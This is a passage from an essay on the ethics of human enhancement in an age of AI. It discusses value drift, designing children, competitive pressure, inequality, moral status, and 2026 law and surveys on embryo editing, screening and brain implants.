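Paul's work on transformative experience explains why the method fails here. Besides parenthood, she discusses an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted all say they love it and that no human could understand why. The person deciding can't fill in the v for being a vampire, because only a vampire knows what it is like, and thinking more carefully won't help. *Transhumanist Values* suggests that people may be equally unable to imagine a radically enhanced life.

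The modification may also change the standards by which people judge a life. Suppose Ruth rates her present life at 70 out of 100 and the enhanced life, as far as she can picture it, at 30. After the modification, she rates the old life at 10 and the new one at 90. Both sets of ratings are correct by the standards she holds at the time, and the formula for comparing the two lives doesn't specify which set to use.

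Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to have a child, but it would be a weak reason for Ruth to risk her marriage and perhaps her existence.

Blackford thinks people have to decide by the values they hold now, but he adds that those values usually include some openness to change. A student may go to university hoping that it will change her tastes, and she can approve of this by her present values without knowing what her new tastes will be. He admits that this doesn't fully solve the problem for a change as dramatic as radical enhancement, and recommends moving in small steps.

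Changing gradually would help Ruth with the early choices, because the first step might be no stranger than a demanding degree, and she could stop if she disliked where it was leading. But the woman deciding whether to take the tenth step would share only 13 per cent of her mind with the Ruth who began. Going one step at a time would therefore leave the largest decisions to people whose values Ruth can't predict.

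### Value drift

Value drift is a change in what a person cares about that comes as a side effect of altering her mind in some other way. Medicine already provides examples. Drugs called dopamine agonists ease the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease, but the brain also uses dopamine to mark what is worth pursuing. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, shopping, sexual behaviour or eating in 17.1 per cent of those who took these drugs, compared with 6.9 per cent of those who didn't. The study observed patients at only one point in time, so it can't by itself prove that the drugs caused the behaviour, but the behaviour often stops when doctors lower the dose.

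Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a harder case, a 62-year-old Dutch man with electrodes deep in his brain. The current allowed him to move but made him manic, and he ran up debts. His judgement was sound when it was off, but he was bedridden. The doctors asked him to choose between the two while the current was off. He chose to have it on and went to live in a psychiatric hospital.

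This is partly because one chemical or circuit in the brain often does several jobs and, as Yudkowsky warns, each part evolved to work with the others as they are. Enhancement might also change a person by affecting memory. People partly rebuild their memories each time they recall them, and Agar suspects that enhancement would interfere with this. The review of his book *Truly Human Enhancement* objects that he has little evidence, and that enhancement might just as well strengthen memory.

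Learning more could change Ruth's values even if her brain worked perfectly. She wants people to be punished only for what they freely chose to do. If a superintelligence gave her a much better theory of how people make decisions, she might find that nothing in it matched her idea of free choice. She would then have to base her concern for fairness on something else or give it up. She could not use her old values to decide which, because they depended on that idea making sense.

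Bostrom replies that values change in ordinary life too, and that technology shouldn't have to meet a stricter standard than migration, a new career or a religious conversion. His best example is growing up. An adult has far greater abilities than she had as an infant and cares about different things, but nobody thinks growing up was a misfortune for her. If people normally matured into posthumans, he argues, they would pity anyone who failed to.

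Agar accepts part of this. Parents don't let eight-year-olds marry or join the army, because the future adult will know better and might regret it. But he says the future adult has this authority over the child's choices because the child is going to grow up, and usually wants to. A person who doesn't plan to become posthuman doesn't have to defer to an imaginary posthuman self who would find her marriage trivial. This answers the claim that staying as she is would be a mistake, but it gives her no reason to refuse if she already wants to change.

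Growing up also differs from modification in practical ways. Children have few settled commitments to lose, and billions of people have grown up before them, so parents know roughly what to expect. Bostrom's comparison shows that a person can survive a great change in values and be glad of it, but not that an untested change would be equally safe.

Education differs from drift partly in how it changes people. Agar uses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping humans. The victims keep all their memories but acquire the aliens' values, can't question them, and start converting everyone else. If survival depends only on memory, they have survived. A good teacher may also change what a student cares about, but the student can argue, ask for reasons and reject them.

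Ruth could ask for something similar. After each step, she would explain any change in her values to people who had not yet taken it, and they would judge whether her reasons were good. If she had stopped caring about her husband and could give no reason, they would treat it as damage. Later, her reasons might depend on concepts that unenhanced people could not follow, and only people one step behind her could check them. Each group would then vouch for the next, and unenhanced people would have to trust the whole chain.

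## What would modification mean for children and for people who stay unmodified?

Ruth could ask for reasons at every stage and refuse the next step. A child whose parents choose her genes can do neither, because they choose while she is an embryo. But parents decide almost everything for small children, who don't consent to vaccination or to the first language they learn either, so an objection to designing children needs a reason beyond the lack of consent.

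### Four views on designing a child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), argued that people can see their lives as their own to shape partly because nobody else chose their natural traits. A teenager can argue with the ambitions her parents press on her and eventually reject them, but she can't reject a genetic change they made in the same way. The relationship is also unequal, since she can never design her parents. Habermas made an exception for preventing severe disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would have agreed.

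However, people whose genes are left to chance don't choose them either. Upbringing also has effects that nobody can undo, such as a first language. And a general gain in intelligence should make a child better at questioning her parents' plans. Habermas's objection is much stronger against changes to what a child wants. If parents could edit a daughter to enjoy obedience, she would judge the edit using the desires it had given her. Adults who let an AI change them face the same circularity.

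Embryo editing can injure a child in a way that embryo selection can't. When a couple picks one embryo out of ten, they don't alter the child. If they had picked another, she would not exist and a sibling would. So if her life is worth living, she can hardly complain that the choice made her worse off, which Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. An edited child can complain, because the same embryo could have grown up unedited. Either child might still resent being somebody's project.

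The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980) that parents can violate a child's right to choose her work or religion before she is old enough to use it, by making sure that she will have no choice left as an adult. He discussed Amish parents who won the right in the US Supreme Court in 1972 to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Those children could become farmers but not easily engineers. By Feinberg's standard, parents could give a child a better memory, since it opens more careers than it closes, but not a brain so specialized for mathematics that she found other people's company unbearable.

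Claudia Mills replied in 2003 that no upbringing keeps every future open. A child who practices the violin has less time to swim, and a child who tries everything won't master any of it. So a right to an open future can't entitle a child to as many options as possible. It can still entitle her to a reasonable number, including the option of abandoning the life her parents had in mind.

In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), Michael Sandel of Harvard argued that children are gifts, and that parents who design them show a drive for mastery that crowds out acceptance. He was nearly as critical of parents who drill their children for sport and elite schools. He also expected enhancement to weaken solidarity, because people share the cost of bad luck partly because it could strike anyone. If parents could choose their children's abilities, successful people might think they owed others nothing,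 and neighbours might blame a disabled child's parents for not preventing the disability.

The philosopher Frances Kamm answered that parents can want good qualities for a child who doesn't yet exist and still love unconditionally whoever arrives. A woman who takes folic acid while pregnant does both. This answers the point about attitudes but not the one about solidarity, which is a prediction about what happens when many people make such choices and could come true even if all the parents were loving.

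In "Procreative Beneficence" (2001), Julian Savulescu argued that couples have a duty to choose, from the children they could have, the one expected to have the best life, given the available information. If two embryos are alike except that one has a predisposition to asthma, nearly everyone would implant the other. Savulescu saw no reason to treat genes for intelligence differently, even if selecting them maintained or increased inequality. He would allow doctors to persuade parents but not to compel them.

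His argument depends on extending the asthma case to intelligence. Asthma makes almost any life a little worse, while the benefit of a higher IQ is less certain. Ruut Veenhoven and Yowon Choi (2012) reviewed 23 studies and found no correlation between individuals' intelligence and their happiness, although countries with higher average scores tended to be happier (they also tend to be richer). Savulescu can reply that parents should weigh the duty against their own interests and everyone else's. But then the duty would be weak for a couple who would have to go through IVF to give their child a few more IQ points.

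### Children designed for a task

Supporters of the safety case for genetic enhancement want enhanced people partly so that some of them will solve alignment. Parents have long had children for a purpose, such as working on a farm or inheriting a throne. In 2000 an American couple had a son, Adam Nash, from an embryo they had selected so that blood from his umbilical cord could treat his sister's fatal anaemia. This required no sacrifice from him and was finished within weeks of his birth, whereas working on alignment would take a whole career.

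Upbringing is a closer comparison. László Polgár, a Hungarian educational psychologist, decided before he had children to raise them to be geniuses, and he chose chess. His daughter Judit became the strongest woman player in history, and she and her sisters have spoken warmly of their childhood, so a planned life can go well. But these were three children in one family, and they could have stopped playing without anyone suffering for it. A girl who learned at seven that her genes had cost a great deal of money, and that humanity's survival might depend on her, would find it much harder to choose a different career, such as playing the cello.

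A fair programme would have to accept it as a success if a child became a cellist instead of working on AI. It would raise general abilities, tell the children the truth about their origins, and give its funders no claim on their work. This conflicts with the aim of safety, because clever people who are free to choose might join AI companies or ignore AI altogether, as most clever people do now. To prevent that, the programme would have to select for motives as well as intellect, perhaps for altruism or anxiety about disaster, and Habermas's objection applies most strongly to those changes.

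A child's modifications may also become obsolete, because they would suit the machines her parents could foresee, and AI changes far faster than children grow. Implants make this problem worse. Vinge suspected that a fast link would work only if the brain grew up with it. If he was right, waiting until the child could consent would rule out the link. Parents of deaf babies face a similar deadline, because cochlear implants work best when fitted early, but those parents can rely on decades of results, and the device provides a sense that most people have. An enhanced infant would also depend for life on one company's hardware, and the company might stop supporting it. Second Sight, an American maker of retinal implants, did so around 2019, when more than 350 people had its product in their eyes.

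### When refusing costs too much

Adults can refuse modification for themselves, but competition can put them at a disadvantage if they do. Suppose two equally good candidates want a job worth 100 to each of them. The money, pain and risk of an implant add up to a loss of 20 for its owner. An enhanced candidate beats an unenhanced one nine times out of ten, and if both or neither are enhanced, each has an even chance. The table gives one candidate's expected result.

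| | Rival declines the implant | Rival accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| She declines | 50 | 10 |
| She accepts | 70 | 30 |

Whatever her rival does, she is better off accepting. Her rival reasons the same way, so both freely choose to accept and end up with 30 each, although they would have had 50 each if both had declined.

The trap exists because someone gets the job whether or not the candidates are enhanced. If enhancement also made the winner more productive, raising the job's value to 150, two enhanced candidates would each expect 55, which is more than the 50 they would expect if neither were enhanced. Whether enhancement leaves people better off therefore depends largely on how much of its benefit comes from outdoing others.

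Companies often sell the competitive advantage. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* quotes Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, on giving parents a child with "a three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". The claim isn't absurd, because a small gain in IQ can greatly raise the chance of a very high score. For an average child, 5 extra points would raise the chance of scoring above 145 from about 1.3 in 1,000 to 3.8 in 1,000. But if every applicant's parents had bought the same service, MIT would not admit three times as many students.

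Employers and armies can also pressure people directly to accept modification. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, expect the problem to be hardest in the military, where soldiers have to obey orders and an implant might carry medical risks. In civilian work, they are more concerned with headsets that read brain activity through the scalp. Some Chinese schools have tried such headbands to track pupils' attention. Erler and Müller don't think it is necessarily wrong for an employer to require a headset, since employers already require training courses. They think a better objection is cognitive liberty, a proposed right to be free from unwanted interference with one's brain processes, and ask whether it covers letting the mind wander at work.

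Brain surgery isn't comparable to job training, because an employee can't undo it. Existing law only partly protects such an employee. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 stops most employers from using a person's genes in hiring. An employer could not ask whether a candidate's parents had selected her for her genes, but could still hire whoever did best on a hiring test. Refusing modification may also become harder without any pressure from employers, as services stop catering for people who decline. Drivers without a smartphone already have this problem in car parks that take payment only through an app.

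### Who would get it

The effect of enhancement on inequality depends on who gets it and who gains most from it. If everyone gained 7 IQ points, the gaps between people would stay the same. If only the richest tenth did, a new gap would open between children who already attend different schools and live in different neighbourhoods. A treatment that mainly helped people with low ability would narrow the gaps, and the memory implants tested so far have tended to help most where memory was weak.

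Current prices favour the rich. In 2025, Herasight charged up to $50,000 for embryo screening, on top of the cost of IVF. Genetic gains can also build up in families. If selected children have children with one another and select again, a gain of 7 points per generation could open a gap of as much as 21 points in three generations. If they have children with unselected partners, half of each gain is lost in the next generation. Three generations take most of a century, so this matters little for keeping up with AI, but it would matter a good deal to the society those families lived in.

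Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, told CNN she fears a future in which rich parents curate their children while poor children are "unable to compete in a democracy" (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). She added that the country where this would happen can't provide safe schools with well-paid teachers. An essay in The Conversation also argues that enhancement developed in today's unequal world would greatly increase inequality, with possibly catastrophic results for most people.

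The philosopher Allen Buchanan is more hopeful. He argues that many enhancements would resemble literacy, which benefits each reader more when other people can read too, and that governments would want to spread anything that made citizens more productive. There are precedents for wider access. Reading a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000, and Israel pays for its citizens' IVF until they have two children. But Buchanan's argument relies on governments needing productive citizens, and capable AI may remove that need. Even if access spreads later, the first enhanced people may do lasting damage if they use their advantage to write the rules for everyone else.

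### Would enhanced people count for more?

People can differ in wealth or ability and still have equal moral status, meaning that each person's interests and rights count equally for that person's own sake. Most people think a mouse has some moral status, a human has more, and all humans have the same. They therefore think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, even if the five are far more intelligent. Radical enhancement might give some people a higher moral status than others.

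In "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009), Buchanan argued that enhancement would not give some people a higher moral status than others. On his account, anyone who can give and respond to reasons and be held responsible has full moral status, and reasoning better does not raise it. People already differ enormously in how well they reason, and nobody concludes that a physicist has a stronger right to life than a postman. Buchanan challenged his opponents to describe an ability that would give its owner a higher moral status than persons have, and thought nobody had managed it.

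The ethicist Jeff McMahan found the threshold harder to defend. Most people think humans have higher moral status than mice because of their mental capacities. If capacities matter that much below the threshold, its defenders have to explain why they stop mattering above it, particularly if an enhanced person differed from ordinary people as much as ordinary people differ from mice. McMahan thought that believers in human equality could not easily dismiss the possibility that enhanced people would have higher status.

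Agar goes further in a 2013 paper. He points out that rocks have no moral status, creatures that can feel have some and persons have more, and he thinks that beings with a still higher status are probably possible. No one can describe the capacity that would give them this status, but he doesn't count that against the idea, because a mouse couldn't describe personhood either. He calls such beings "post-persons" and concludes that people should not create them. Scientists kill mice to find treatments for people, and in an emergency post-persons might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people in the same way. Those people would have a serious complaint, but a post-person who was never created would not.

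The series has only three steps and Agar chose them, so it is weak evidence for a fourth. Buchanan's critics also have to explain why something nobody can describe should outweigh a right that people can describe. But the danger to unmodified people doesn't depend on which philosopher is correct. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, many because officials had judged them feeble-minded, and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927. It was enough that powerful people thought poorly of the victims' intelligence, even though nobody had shown that the victims had lower moral status.

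Buchanan worries that unmodified people could lose some legal rights even if society still regarded them as equals. Society already regards adults and children as equals but lets only adults sign contracts. The competence a person needs depends on how complicated life is. If enhanced people and machines made contracts that no ordinary person could follow, they might sincerely decide that unmodified adults needed guardians. An unmodified farmer would then keep her right to life but lose the right to sell her own land. If lawmakers were willing, they could prevent this by tying legal competence to ordinary human abilities and requiring important documents to be in a form that people with those abilities can understand.

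Enhanced people have a selfish reason to accept that everyone above a certain threshold has equal moral status. If status rose with intellect instead, a superintelligence with experiences and interests of its own would rank as far above them as they claimed to rank above everyone else. The threshold would protect both enhanced and unmodified people from being given lower status than a more intelligent being.

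### What the law allows at the end of 2026

The law is strictest about heritable editing. About 70 countries prohibit it, by Hunt's count. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, allows doctors to change a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they don't aim to change the genome of descendants. According to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing*, 29 countries have ratified it. The United Kingdom has not, but its Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act bans clinics from implanting embryos with altered DNA (with an exception for replacing faulty mitochondria), and the maximum penalty is ten years in prison. China imprisoned the scientist He Jiankui for three years after he announced the first edited babies in 2018, and has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

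The United States blocks trials involving heritably modified embryos through a condition in its annual budget. Section 734 of the funding law for fiscal 2026, the U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37*, forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to acknowledge any application for such a trial. The agency must treat the application as if it had never arrived, so it can't approve the trial or explain what evidence it would want. The condition doesn't stop privately funded work on embryos that are never implanted, and it expires with the funding law. Congress has renewed it since 2015, and FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* reported that the House measure for fiscal 2027 contained it again.

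At least two American companies, Cathy Tie's Origin Genomics in New York and the Altman-backed Preventive, hope to change this and are testing editing tools. Tie wants enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). One of her investors, Nicole Ezra, had most of her large intestine removed at 13 because of an inherited condition that leads to cancer. Several rounds of IVF produced one embryo without the mutation, but she lost that pregnancy. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, doubts that disease is the whole motive and told NPR that such companies are really in the business of "baby — improvement". Tie denies this. Alta Charo, a professor emerita of law, fears that clinics will open in countries with looser rules.

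In 2026, teams led by Kathy Niakan at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli at Columbia edited donated human embryos using base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. This damaged chromosomes far less than older methods did. But some embryos had the edit in only part of their cells, and both teams found changes in places they had not meant to alter. One of Egli's targets was PCSK9, a gene that affects cholesterol. Zoloth used it to show how treatment could slip into enhancement, since the child might never have fallen ill without the edit and could have taken a drug instead.

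Three bodies representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a global ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing in May 2025, in Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They repeated the request that November, after reports about the start-ups, in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, also wants a temporary moratorium. So do Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, partly because most at-risk couples can select a healthy embryo instead and so have no medical need for editing. Writing in the journal JAMA in October, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for enforceable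 international rules (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026). A moratorium would allow time to test safety, but ten years is too short to learn how even one edited child turned out as an adult.

Embryo screening falls under much lighter rules in the United States. No federal law limits the traits parents may select, and the FDA doesn't review the tests before companies sell them. Nucleus Genomics has advertised in New York with the slogan "Have your best baby" and offers to screen for up to 2,000 traits, according to NDTV's *Want A Tall, Smart Child?*. British clinics may test embryos only for purposes listed by law, chiefly to detect conditions that carry a significant risk of serious disability or illness, so they can't screen for IQ. But The Guardian reported in December 2025 that couples had obtained their embryos' genetic data from British clinics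 and sent it to Herasight in America for ranking. Medindia's *Hidden Ethical & Legal Risks in IVF Embryo Selection* describes a review of the rules by Tetsuya Ishii of Hokkaido University, who wants stronger oversight.

American law counts anything meant to affect the body's structure or functions as a medical device, so a brain implant would need approval even if it were meant for healthy people. Before a trial, the FDA weighs the risk to volunteers against the benefit they can expect and the knowledge to be gained. An implant may let a paralysed person use a computer again, but a healthy person can already use one, so the same surgery is very hard to justify for them. Approval is still possible, since the FDA does approve some devices for healthy people, such as cosmetic breast implants. Once an implant is on the market for paralysis, doctors may also use it for other conditions, though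 wanting to be more intelligent probably doesn't legally count as one.

The European Union regulates some non-medical brain stimulators almost as strictly as implants, but its detailed safety rules for them cover only devices that stay outside the body. Nobody has yet written rules for implants in healthy people.

UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers medical devices, games and what UNESCO calls "human enhancement", and applies both to brain recordings and to other data that could be used to infer mental states. According to Smedley (2025), the standard advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that the standard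 isn't binding. An employer who ignored it would break the law only in a country that had passed its own law on the matter.

A few places have passed laws on neural data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete brain recordings from a former senator's headset. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed. California's law covers signals from any part of the nervous system but not facts inferred from other data, while Connecticut's covers only the central nervous system. The American laws control who may collect, keep or sell a recording. They barely regulate what a device may write into a brain, which would matter most to someone whom an AI was modifying.

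### What people say in surveys

Public opinion is more permissive than the law on genome editing against disease. In February, Ipsos (2026) asked people in the UK, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy whether they supported several uses of embryos and genome editing. The Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026), which reports the 8,688 responses, found more support than opposition in every country for all three uses of editing. The most popular was editing an embryo intended for pregnancy "to help eliminate a severe or life-threatening condition". Majorities supported this everywhere except Italy, though it is illegal in all four countries. Norah Fogarty, who works on gene therapy at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that the strength of support for clinical use surprised her.

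Support falls when the purpose is enhancement. In a similar survey that the Progress Educational Trust commissioned in the UK alone in March 2022, 53 per cent supported editing to prevent severe conditions such as cystic fibrosis, but only 20 per cent supported letting parents choose features such as height, eye colour or intelligence. Among people aged 16 to 24, 38 per cent supported letting parents choose such features.

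The wording of a question can change the answer. Edmond Awad and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 people in the United States and China about embryo testing, according to NUS Yong Loo Lin School of Medicine's *Embryo screening choices reveal a gap between attitudes and actions* (2026). They asked about avoiding low IQ, whereas earlier surveys had asked about selecting for high IQ. The researchers think this change in wording may explain much of the difference in results, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute (2026). Both questions describe choosing the embryo with the higher score, but avoiding low IQ sounds more like preventing a disability.

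Americans liked brain implants much less than gene editing when the Pew Research Center asked about both in November 2021. Pew described the implant as a computer chip that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13 per cent thought its widespread use would be good for society, and 56 per cent thought it would be bad. A majority also expected the chips to widen the gap between rich and poor. For gene editing that would greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, 30 per cent thought widespread use would be good for society, 30 per cent thought it would be bad, and most of the rest were unsure.

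People who disapprove of embryo screening sometimes still want it for their own family. Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to imagine that they were already using IVF and could have their embryos screened for free to raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 per cent. Thirty-eight per cent said they would be more likely than not to accept.
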